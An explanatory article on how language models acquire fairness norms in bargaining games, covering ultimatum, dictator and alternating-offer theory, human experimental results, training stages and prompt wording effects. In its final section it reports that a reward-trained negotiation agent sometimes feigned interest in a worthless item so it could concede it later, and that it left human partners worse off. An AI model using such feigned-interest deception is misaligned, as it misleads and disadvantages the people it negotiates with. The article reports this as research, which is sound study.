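# Human negotiation text in pretraining as a source of language models' fairness norms

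## Bargaining games and the stages of model training

When asked to divide a sum of money or haggle over a price, large language models show characteristic patterns in what they offer, reject and concede, even if nobody has told them what counts as fair. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked each of six models to divide a sum, such as $100, between itself and a person. Both would get their shares if the person accepted the division, and neither would get anything otherwise. Araujo and Uhlig fitted a regression to the answers of a mid-sized model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and estimated its offer at $50.

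The model's offer of 50 has several possible sources. Many people would offer half, and the model learned from a large amount of human writing. Economists have also published thousands of experiments on this game, and some of those papers are probably in the training text. After learning to predict text, the model went through further training meant to make it a pleasant and useful assistant. Anyone who wants a different default needs to know which of these matters most, because the fix might require changing the text or the later training.

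A fairness norm is a shared expectation about which division of a gain is acceptable, such as an equal split or one proportional to each side's contribution. A model's default split is the division it proposes when given no persona or instruction about fairness.

### The games and what self-interest predicts

Economists study bargaining with a few stylized games. For each game, they work out what a player who cares only about their own money would do, then compare real behavior with that benchmark.

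The dictator game is the barest of them. One player divides a sum and the other has to take whatever comes. A self-interested dictator gives nothing. Since the recipient cannot retaliate, fear of refusal cannot explain a gift, and something else has to. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a standard formula in which breaking a norm carries a psychological cost:

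u = x − γ(c − c\*)² if c < c\*, and u = x otherwise.

In this formula, x is the money the player keeps, c is what the player gives, c\* is what the norm prescribes, and γ measures how much the player minds falling short. If a dictator has $100 and the norm is an equal split, then x = 100 − c and c\* = 50. The best gift is then 50 − 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative. The dictator gives $40 when γ = 0.05 and nothing when γ is 0.01 or less. So a gift of $30 or $40 is no evidence against an equal-split norm, because the dictator may hold that norm weakly.

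The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The prediction for self-interested players comes from backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. Suppose the sum is $100 and offers come in whole dollars.

1. The responder moves last. Facing an offer of y dollars, the responder gets y by accepting and 0 by rejecting. Any offer of $1 or more therefore beats rejection, and at $0 the responder has no reason to prefer either answer.
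2. The proposer can work this out in advance. Every offer from $1 upward will succeed, so each dollar beyond the first is a dollar lost for no gain.
3. The proposer offers $1 and keeps $99. (If the responder would also accept zero, the proposer offers zero.)

The responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest share they accept, is therefore about 1%. Experimenters can measure it directly by asking the responder for a minimum acceptable offer.

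That argument depends mainly on step 1. Suppose instead that the responder plans to refuse anything below $50, and the proposer believes it. Then $50 is the proposer's best offer, and neither side gains by changing its own plan alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, every possible division of the sum can be the outcome of one. Getting a single answer requires a stricter condition, called subgame perfection, under which each plan must also make sense at decisions that never come up. The threat to refuse fails this condition because it is not credible: a self-interested responder who really faced an offer of $30 would take it.

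People do not play this way: on average they offer 40–50% of the sum, and responders often reject low offers. That creates a complication for anyone reading motives off a number. Given how often real responders refuse, Güth and Kocher report, an offer of half or of around 40% is the one that earns a proposer the most. The DeepSeek model's $50 is thus compatible with plain greed, provided the greedy party expects a human on the other side. (When the other side is another AI, the fitted offer drops to $38. A calculation about human refusals would produce a drop like that, but so would other things.)

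In alternating-offers bargaining, a player who rejects an offer makes the next proposal, and this can continue without limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the game for self-interested players. Suppose both players are equally patient, and call the proposer's share x. A responder who rejects becomes the proposer next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The responder gets δ/(1 + δ).

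If δ is 0.5, the split is about 67 to 33. At 0.9 it is 53 to 47, and at 0.99 it is almost exactly even. Ray (2006) proves in his lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* that this is the only subgame-perfect division, and gives the first proposer's share under unequal patience as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). A first proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing someone at 0.8 would get 71%. The split also depends heavily on the form of the delay cost. Rubinstein showed that if each side instead pays a fixed fee per round, a first proposer with the lower fee takes the whole sum.

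An even split by a language model in a game with many rounds is very weak evidence of fairness, because patient, entirely selfish players reach the same split. In all these solutions, selfish players with full information agree at once, without the gradual exchange of concessions that people usually mean by bargaining.

In price haggling, each side has a reservation point, a price beyond which it will not go, and usually keeps it private. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls the distance between the two points the bargaining range and notes that it can be negative, in which case there is no deal unless someone changes their limit. When the range is positive, the prices inside it form the zone of possible agreement, which the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes as the outcomes both parties would prefer to an impasse. If a seller will accept no less than $60 and a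 buyer will pay no more than $100, the zone runs from $60 to $100, and an equal split of the $40 gain means a price of $80.

Self-interest yields no single price here. A seller who knows the buyer's limit and can make one final offer gets close to $100, while a buyer in the same position pays little more than $60. Two patient players who know both limits and take turns end near $80. When the limits are private, even long delays and failed deals are consistent with self-interest, since holding out is one way for a seller to persuade a buyer that the seller's minimum is high. A bargainer's concession pattern is the size and timing of its concessions over the rounds. A self-interested bargainer concedes only when it is likely to lose more by holding out than by conceding. A bargainer who steadily moves toward the middle because the other side just did is not following this rule.

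### How a model is made

The fully open Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published their data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training began with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, mostly from web pages, academic papers and similar text. At this stage the model is given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and is adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. No step in this process singles out bargaining, so anything the model learns about dividing money is a by-product of predicting sentences in which people do so.

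The next stage, midtraining, still trained the model to predict the next token, but on text selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. It used another 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the earlier amount. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that combines more specialized data with some general text. A short final stage on long documents then produced the Olmo 3 base model.

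A base model continues text and has no fixed character, so if the text so far is a dialogue with a miser, the likely continuation is miserly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a paper about safety, uses the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviors from which a base model draws when it has to act as a particular persona. A base model's bargaining default can be thought of in the same way, as a distribution of offers and refusals that depends on the text the model learned from and the persona the prompt gives it.

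Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the main Olmo 3 models, it had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores reflect human judgments of quality. Olmo 3 relied largely on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Other developers order the steps differently; the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference optimization.

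"Post-training" covers steps that may push a model in different directions. Ratings from people might favor generosity and tact, whereas rewards for correct mathematics could just as well favor working out the equilibrium. The Olmo and Apertus developers released a copy of the model after each step, so researchers can look for the step at which a behavior changes, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example conversations.

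The training stages overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked chains of reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A base model may therefore have already seen some assistant-like material, so its offers can't be read as a product of human text alone.

### Three candidate sources

Suppose the default comes from norms in human text generally, such as novels, advice columns and forum arguments about splitting the rent. The model should then offer about half whether or not the other side has a veto, because everyday talk of fair shares seldom depends on who can refuse. As a responder, it should reject insulting offers even though it then gets nothing, so its threshold should be well above 1%. In haggling, it should concede in modest steps, match the other side's steps and settle near the middle. The base model should already show these patterns,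 though with wide variation, because human writing includes stingy people too. The patterns should also persist when the story changes from an economics experiment to, say, two siblings dividing an inheritance. Araujo and Uhlig call this kind of behavior "Human Mode".

If a model is recalling published research, its behavior should depend on whether it reproduces the theory or the experiments, which conflict. A model that reproduces the theory offers $1, accepts $1 and makes no concession without a reason when haggling. A model that reproduces the experiments offers 40–50% in the ultimatum game and refuses offers below roughly 20%, but gives much less in the dictator game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average human gift of about 28% in the dictator game. This gap between the two games helps identify recall of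 the experiments, since a plain equal-split norm does not produce it. The prediction for concessions is weaker, but textbook tactics are most likely to appear. In either case, the effect should fade once a researcher disguises the game so that it no longer resembles the published one.

Araujo and Uhlig mention a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy answers from the experimental literature, and conclude from the models' written explanations that it plays little or no role. That conclusion seems premature, because they also warn that such explanations do not reliably show how an offer came about, and a fair number of the explanations mention Nash equilibria or tit-for-tat, sometimes wrongly. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence against rote copying. They found a direction in the internal activity of a small Llama model that separates generous from selfish answers in the dictator game.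 Pushing the model along this direction also raised its offers and its minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game. The model seems to have something more general than a memorized answer to one game, although all the games in that test are common in the same literature.

If post-training for helpfulness is the source, the model's default behavior should depend on whom it is serving. An accommodating assistant playing for itself against a person would offer at least half and perhaps more (a hyper-fair offer), accept poor offers rather than disappoint anyone, and concede early and in large steps. When it advises a user, the same disposition should make it offer less and concede less readily, because the user's money is at stake. The larger Llama model that Araujo and Uhlig tested fits at least the direction of this prediction. It gave another AI nearly everything when playing for itself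 and about a fifth when advising a human. The base model should show much less of this pattern, or none.

An offer of $50 to a person fits all three accounts. Differences between companies' models do not settle which account is right either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The models had similar strategic skill, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The developer predicted the rate better than model size did. Affonso attributes the shared skill to formal and logical text in pretraining, and the differences to each company's training pipeline. That is plausible, but the companies' pretraining data also differ, and outsiders cannot inspect most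 of them. Comparing one base model with its own post-trained version is much more informative.

If generosity rises during post-training, even that comparison can't show whether the training created it or made a kind of answer already present in human text more likely. Tice and colleagues found that changes they had made to pretraining text still affected their models' behavior, though more weakly, after fine-tuning and preference optimization.

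## How people divide money, and what gets written down

A language model can learn bargaining norms only from what people wrote, and what people write about dividing money may not match how they divide it. Economists have measured this behavior for more than forty years, so researchers can compare it with the writing.

### Offers and refusals in the laboratory

In September 1977, his first month as a professor in Cologne, Werner Güth received 1,000 German marks to run experiments. Güth and Kocher recall that bargaining experiments at the time usually let people talk freely face to face, so looks, trust or an old acquaintance could affect the outcome. Güth wanted a much simpler bargain with as few of these influences as possible. This led to the first ultimatum game experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

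*Bargaining experiments*, a set of lecture slides by Falk, describes an experiment in which 21 proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. They offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered exactly half. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4 to deny the proposer the other 2.80. When experienced players played a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders also refused more often, rejecting five of the 21 offers.

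Later experiments confirmed the basic pattern. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40.4% of the sum and responders refused 16.2% of offers. The size of the sum had little effect on the share offered, which fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sum in the data (0.0035% of a country's annual income per person) and the largest (17.6%). Responders refused less often when the sum was larger, but it took a 48% increase in the sum to prevent as many refusals as a one-percentage-point increase in their share.

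Refusal rates also depend on how the experimenter asks. They were about 13 percentage points higher in studies where responders named their minimum in advance than in studies where they answered an actual offer. Anyone comparing a model's acceptance threshold with a human one should check which method the human study used.

The equal split is a norm for windfalls. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which participants bid at auction to be proposer or responder, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and proposers offered about a third of it, roughly in proportion to what each side had paid. In another experiment, people who became proposers by doing well on a quiz also moved away from equal splits.

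Much of proposers' generosity comes from the recipient's power to reject the offer. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 616 treatments of the dictator game, in which the recipient has no such power, and found an average gift of 28%, though 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and about 5% gave everything. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalyzed the data and found most of the results robust. The important exception was that dictators gave significantly less when they could also take money from the recipient, an effect Engel had not found.

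In *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, Jiao and Zhao (2023) had the same 236 young adults in China play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Participants offered about 37% as proposers but gave less than half as much (15–17%) as dictators, whose recipients couldn't refuse. An experiment by Bolton and Zwick, which Falk summarizes, traces the difference to the money proposers normally lose when an offer is refused. In this experiment, responders who refused lost their own share, but proposers kept theirs either way. By the last five rounds, every proposer was making the offer that self-interest predicts.

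### Deriving an acceptance threshold

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explain refusals by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. If one player gets x and the other gets y, the first player's utility is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0).

Here a measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and b how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than a. A purely selfish player has a = b = 0.

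Take a sum of 1 and an offer s of less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth

s − a(1 − 2s) = s(1 + 2a) − a.

Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so its utility is 0. The responder accepts if s(1 + 2a) is at least a, which gives the acceptance threshold:

s = a/(1 + 2a).

The threshold is 0.5/2, or 25%, for a = 0.5 and 1/3, or about 33%, for a = 1. A selfish responder has a threshold of zero, and as a increases the threshold approaches 50% without reaching it. Fehr and Schmidt think the evidence suggests that at least some people have an a as high as 4, which would give them a threshold of about 44%.

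A few such responders can make a selfish proposer look fair. Suppose half the responders have a = 0.5 and half have a = 1. A selfish proposer who offers $25 out of $100 keeps $75 half the time, or $37.50 on average. An offer of $34 is always accepted and leaves the proposer $66.

The model can also explain why players sometimes refuse an offer and then ask for less money in experiments with several rounds, where the sum shrinks after each refusal. In three such studies on Falk's slides, players refused 14–16% of first offers, and 65–81% of those who refused then asked for less money than they had just turned down. For a player with a = 1, an offer of $30 out of $100 has a utility of 30 − 40 = −10. If the sum then shrinks to $50, an equal split pays only $25 but has a utility of 25, so this player does better by refusing and asking for less.

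The model fits dictators less well. A dictator who is ahead and gives away one more dollar loses $1 but narrows the gap by $2. This is worth doing only if b is above 0.5, so the model predicts gifts of half or nothing, but many people give 20% or 30%. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' choices call for a nonlinear version, and the squared penalty in Niszczota and Antoniou's formula allows gifts between nothing and half.

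Fehr and Schmidt also assume that players judge an outcome by comparing it with an equal split. They defend this for the laboratory, where strangers receive their roles at random, and say that in general the standard comes from complicated social comparisons. Their formula can therefore measure how strongly someone minds falling short of a norm, but the norm has to be specified separately.

### Differences between societies

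In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared the ultimatum game with a market game in which several proposers competed for one responder. Market outcomes matched the self-interested prediction in all four cities, so translation, currency or the experimenters are unlikely to have caused the differences between cities in the ultimatum game.

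Those differences appeared only in later rounds. According to Falk, the most common first-round offer was half in every city. By the tenth round it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but it had dropped to 40–45% in Tokyo and 40% in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem were the most likely to accept any given offer up to 60%, followed by those in Tokyo. Proposers in every city seem to have started from the same norm and then learned how far below half they could go without being rejected.

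There is some reason to doubt national averages, though. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while a later study by Buchan and colleagues found the reverse, with an average offer of 51% among 11 participants in Japan. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that such studies usually test one city per country, so nobody knows whether Pittsburgh differs more from Tokyo than from New York. In their pooled data, offers did not differ significantly between world regions, but refusal rates did. Responders in Asia refused more often than Americans, and responders in the eastern United States refused more often than those in the west.

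Attempts to link such differences to broad cultural traits have had mixed results. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no link between ultimatum behavior and a country's individualism score, though proposers offered less in countries with more respect for authority. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that national individualism predicts results in a set of experimental tasks that includes the dictator game. Jiao and Zhao tried to produce the difference by priming participants to think in collectivist or individualist terms. Here too, only responders' behavior differed. Ultimatum offers were 37% in both groups, but the collectivist group accepted 79% of offers and the individualist group 73%.

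Much larger differences appeared when Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Falk's summary gives average offers from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. People did not always refuse low offers. The Machiguenga refused one offer out of 21, and the Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 of theirs, which averaged 37%. But Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who were offered 33% on average, refused 13 of 55 offers. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people relied more on markets in daily life.

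Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers made hyper-fair offers, meaning more than half, and responders refused many of them. The Fehr–Schmidt model cannot explain these refusals. In the model, accepting a share s above half gives the responder a utility of s − b(2s − 1), which runs from 0.5 at an equal split to 1 − b when the responder gets everything. Because b is below 1, accepting is always better than getting nothing. Henrich and colleagues trace the refusals to local customs of competitive gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift makes the recipient obligated and subordinate to the giver. Güth and Kocher note that people elsewhere also refuse generous offers, but rarely. A bargainer who learned only that people refuse stingy offers would be wrong about the Au, and no value of a would correct the mistake.

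### Texts that carry the norms

The participants in this bargaining wrote very little. Most chose a number or pressed a button, and the surviving text is researchers' descriptions of what they did. In 2013 Güth and Kocher counted more than 24,000 Google Scholar results for "ultimatum bargaining", which would come to about 240 million words if each were a 10,000-word paper. Training sets probably contain much less than that, because many papers are behind paywalls, but textbooks, lecture slides and popular articles repeat the same findings.

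These papers also repeat a conclusion far more often than they print the underlying data. An introduction typically gives the self-interested prediction, reports that people offer 40–50%, and moves on to the authors' own variation. Someone who read only introductions would know the averages well and have little idea how much people differ. The underlying sample is narrow too: 28 of the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled came from the United States, and in 64% of the results the participants were mostly students of economics or business. (Field of study made no significant difference to behavior in their data, so the second imbalance may matter less than it seems.)

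Transcripts of people bargaining are scarce by comparison. Computer scientists have built several collections, mainly to train and test negotiating programs, by paying workers on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to bargain by text chat.

- Deal or No Deal, from Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), has 5,808 dialogues. Two workers see the same small pile of books, hats and balls, each has private point values for the items, and they have to agree who gets what. Both score zero if they fail.
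- CraigslistBargain, from He, Chen and colleagues (2018), has 6,682 dialogues about goods from real Craigslist advertisements. One worker plays the seller. The other plays a buyer with a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price.
- CaSiNo, from Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), has 1,030 dialogues between two campers dividing packages of food, water and firewood. The workers come up with personal reasons for needing each item, and the researchers labeled the tactics in some of the dialogues, including appeals to fairness.

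Together these come to about 13,500 dialogues and, judging by their typical length, roughly 1.5 million words, less than a millionth of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. Their direct contribution to a general-purpose model's default must be tiny unless a developer upsamples them. The bargaining is also unusual, because the participants are strangers with invented goals and very little at stake, and they don't get to keep the items they bargain over.

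Negotiation manuals state norms more openly. They explain how to make a first offer and when to concede, usually to help one party get a better deal. They also recommend arguments that sound fair to the other side, so talk of fairness in a manual may be part of a greedy plan. A model that learned from such passages could make an aggressive offer while talking about a fair price.

Readers remember bargaining scenes from fiction and scripture because they are unusual. In Genesis, Abraham asks God to spare Sodom for the sake of fifty righteous people, then forty-five, forty, thirty, twenty and finally ten, and God agrees each time without making a counteroffer. Web text contains many copies of this passage, but it is a bad guide to ordinary haggling over a price. In the fable behind the phrase "the lion's share", the lion takes everything, and the story presents this as unjust. A language model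 trained on the fable learns both the greedy division and the disapproval of it.

Online forums also contain quarrels over rent, inheritances, wedding costs and restaurant bills, often with a verdict from the readers. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) drew on one such forum for *Scruples*, a dataset of 32,000 real-life anecdotes with 625,000 judgments of who was in the wrong. Only some of the anecdotes concern money, but those come closer than an economics paper to showing how people argue for a division, because the people in them have a history with each other and disagree about which facts matter.

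### How the written record differs from conduct

People can write about dividing money without giving any up, and they behave differently when the money is real. Falk describes an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues comparing the dictator and ultimatum games. With real money, offers shifted sharply toward zero when the responder had no veto, and zero became the most common gift. Offers did not shift this way when the questions were hypothetical. People who describe what they would give are therefore likely to sound more generous than people who are giving. In Cameron's ultimatum experiments in Indonesia, however, unpaid proposers were less generous than paid ones, and unpaid responders refused more often.

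People also give less when they know that no one can see their choices. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith ran a dictator game in which participants knew the experimenter could not see individual choices. About 70% gave nothing, and almost nobody gave more than 30% of the money. Published writing nearly always has an audience, and even people who post on forums under a pseudonym want approval from strangers, so text probably overstates generosity. In the norm formula from the previous section, text is a fairly good source for c\*, the share a norm prescribes, but a poor source for γ, how much people mind falling short of it.

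People also tend to write about a division when something has gone wrong. Two friends who split a taxi fare without discussion leave no text behind. *When do fair beliefs influence bargaining behavior* (Buchan, Croson and Johnson, 2004) gives everyday examples of fairness in negotiation, including buyers who regret paying too much for a car or a house and customers in conflict with a firm. People are likely to write posts or complaints about cases like these. Such writing probably makes refusals and resentment look more common than they are, just as etiquette and advice writing makes equal sharing look more common. A model trained on both could plausibly offer more than people playing for money do, and also demand more before accepting an offer.

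Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive supplies much of the open pretraining data, publishes counts of its pages by main language. English accounts for somewhat more than 40% of pages. Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese and Spanish account for roughly 4–6% each, and Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, for about 0.2%. Developers then change these shares by filtering. The Olmo 3 team kept only web pages that a classifier identified as English, while about 40% of the text used to train the first Apertus models was not in English. A later section covers how much the language of a prompt changes a model's offer.

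The share of text in each language understates how unevenly different societies' bargaining norms are represented, because a society can be described in text that none of its members wrote. Most of what a model could learn about Au gift-giving or Hadza refusals comes from English-language papers by visiting researchers, who chose the game and explained the results. Even in a widely written language, the people who haggle most may write about it less than others do.

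Haggling leaves hardly any written record because the offers are spoken. A listing may preserve the asking price and a receipt the final one, but nobody writes down the offers in between. Dindaroglu and Ertac (2024) studied haggling at the temporary livestock markets that open in Turkey in the week before the Muslim Festival of Sacrifice, where buyers and sellers make alternating offers for sheep and cows. They describe this as one of the few markets in a modern economy where such bargaining is still the dominant way to trade and outsiders can watch it directly.

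## How predicting text produces a default offer

A language model produces a price or a share even in situations that its training text barely covers, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its offer depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles and how such text usually continues.

### From the next token to an offer

In their dictator game prompt, Zhang and colleagues told the model that it was a decision maker paired with another player and asked it to divide $100. It had to reply with only an integer, the other player's share, so the next token was the offer. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most probable tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and used them to compute the average offer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model that Meta released in 2024, the average was $46.40.

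Very different distributions can have the same average. One hypothetical model puts 80% on $50, 16% on $40 and 4% on $0, while another puts 92.8% on $50 and the rest on $0. Both average $46.40, and a program that always picks the most probable token would offer $50 with either model. Other programs draw tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it in effect squares each probability and rescales, which raises the 80% to about 96%. Some of the uniformity in a model's offers can therefore come from the sampling setting.

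To explain why $50 is so probable in the first place, one has to look at the training text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat each training document as the product of a hidden concept that governs how it runs. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out the concept from the words so far. If several concepts remain plausible, its prediction is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each one is. With "text type" in place of "concept", and a simple sum, the probability of an offer is:

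P(offer | prompt) = sum over text types of P(type | prompt) × P(offer | type).

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, uses the same kind of sum for writing style, with one term for each author in the training data.

This invented example has three text types. The offer is an equal split, and the two prompts describe the same division in different words.

| Text type | P(equal split) in such texts | Weight under an everyday prompt | Weight under a technical prompt |
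|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling dialogues | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Everyday advice | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Game-theory texts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Under the everyday prompt, the equal split has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.63. Under the technical prompt, the probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.26. The two cases differ only in the wording of the prompt.

A few words in the prompt can shift the weights this much. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a text type is proportional to how common the type is in training, multiplied by how probable the prompt's words are in texts of that type. To get from the first set of weights to the second, the odds of game theory against advice have to rise from 1:7 to 7:2, a factor of 24.5. Two words that are each about five times as common in game-theory texts as in advice would be about enough, if they are independent clues. The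 ratios for "proposer" and "payoff" are probably much higher.

Changing the training data also changes the weights. Doubling the amount of haggling text in the example lowers the probability of an equal split under the everyday prompt from 0.63 to about 0.58. That is a small effect for a large change in the data, and rewording the prompt has a much larger effect.

Xie and colleagues proved their results for an idealized case in which documents come from a simple statistical process called a hidden Markov model and the language model fits the training text perfectly. They then trained small networks on artificial data and saw similar behavior. Web text is much messier, and its types overlap. The formula can also fit any offer after the fact, since someone can always choose weights that produce it. It can predict an offer only if a researcher fixes the text types beforehand and measures what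 they contain.

An assistant's prompt also suggests a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who must understand a story's characters to continue it. A transcript between a user and a helpful assistant makes helpful replies the likely continuation, even before post-training. On their account, post-training then refines the model's picture of the assistant, and each training example shifts the model toward a character who would have answered that way. If that is right, a developer could change a model's offers without training it on bargaining. Training it to explain tax forms patiently, for example, might shift it toward a character who also splits things evenly. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version of the same argument, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training makes models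 less like personas, so the account may fit future models less well.

### What rewording does to real models

Dictator games provide the clearest evidence that small changes in wording matter. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight post-trained models ten neutral versions of the same request, ten times each, at a temperature of 1. They then varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the user's request). Most models split the sum evenly most of the time. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the currency was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

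The system prompts that companies write for their own assistants also affected offers. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including models from other companies, and the prompt for xAI's Grok did the same for Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt for Claude changed little. These results don't prove that the models were switching between text types. "BTC" is a trader's abbreviation, so a naive reading of the mixture formula would predict stingier offers, but Gemini's became more generous. Attributing that to text about cryptocurrency giveaways would mean choosing the formula's weights to fit a result already known.

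The models from DeepSeek and Anthropic stayed close to an even split under every change, which human text alone does not easily explain. People's gifts vary widely, and sampling at a temperature of 1 does not make offers artificially uniform, so a model that faithfully reproduced the mixture of human writing should make a range of offers. Either people recommend half in nearly all the text that resembles these prompts, or later training has narrowed the distribution.

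When Zhang and colleagues called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a "generous" decision maker in the prompt, it gave away 49.1% on average. When they changed the word to "selfish", it gave 22.1%, and with neither word it gave 46.4%. A mixture of 90% generous and 10% selfish behavior would also give 46.4%, so the model's default is close to its behavior when called generous. However, the model was trained to follow instructions, so the word may work as an instruction as well as a clue about the text.

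Retelling a game as a story doesn't always change the outcome. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in a public goods game, in which players put money into a shared pot that benefits everyone, so each player gains by letting the others pay. One version described the game as community members investing in a project. A larger Llama model contributed about 94% of its money in both versions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed somewhat more in the story version but still tended to keep its money. The paper ran the story version only once per model and the original five times. The story version also kept all the rules and mechanics, and a prompt that spells out contributions and returns may still resemble game-theory text.

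### Agents that only imitated negotiators

Before general-purpose language models, researchers built bargaining agents by training small neural networks on negotiation transcripts. These agents show what imitating human bargaining produces without large-scale pretraining or assistant training.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a network to predict the words in their dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. It averaged 4.7 points out of 10 against human partners, who averaged 5.8.

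An agent can accept offers more often than any of the people it learned from, partly because there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a new one. The single most probable reply is therefore often an acceptance, even when most people would have countered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept a certain offer 40% of the time, always with the word "deal", and otherwise make one of twelve counteroffers, each with a probability of 5%. A program that picks the most probable reply accepts every time. Lewis and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5. At that setting, an agent that treated each reply as a single choice would accept 84% of the time in this example.

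Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the agent bargained with a fixed copy of the imitator in 4,086 simulated conversations, and training made the words that led to high scores more probable. The second, look-ahead, did not change the agent's training. Before each message, the agent wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The table gives average scores with human partners, counting failed negotiations as zero.

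| Agent | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with look-ahead | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitator, the agent with both remedies scored 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94% of the time. Against people, it got better terms in the deals it closed but lost so many deals that its overall score was no better than the plain imitator's. The remedies mainly left its human partners worse off. The agent also sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could concede it later.

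Lewis and colleagues found that people often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a partner who kept repeating the same demand. People refuse low offers in the ultimatum game in the same way, but the network trained to imitate human dialogue had not learned to do this. Its training dialogues probably contained few partners that stubborn, so it had few examples of how people respond to them.

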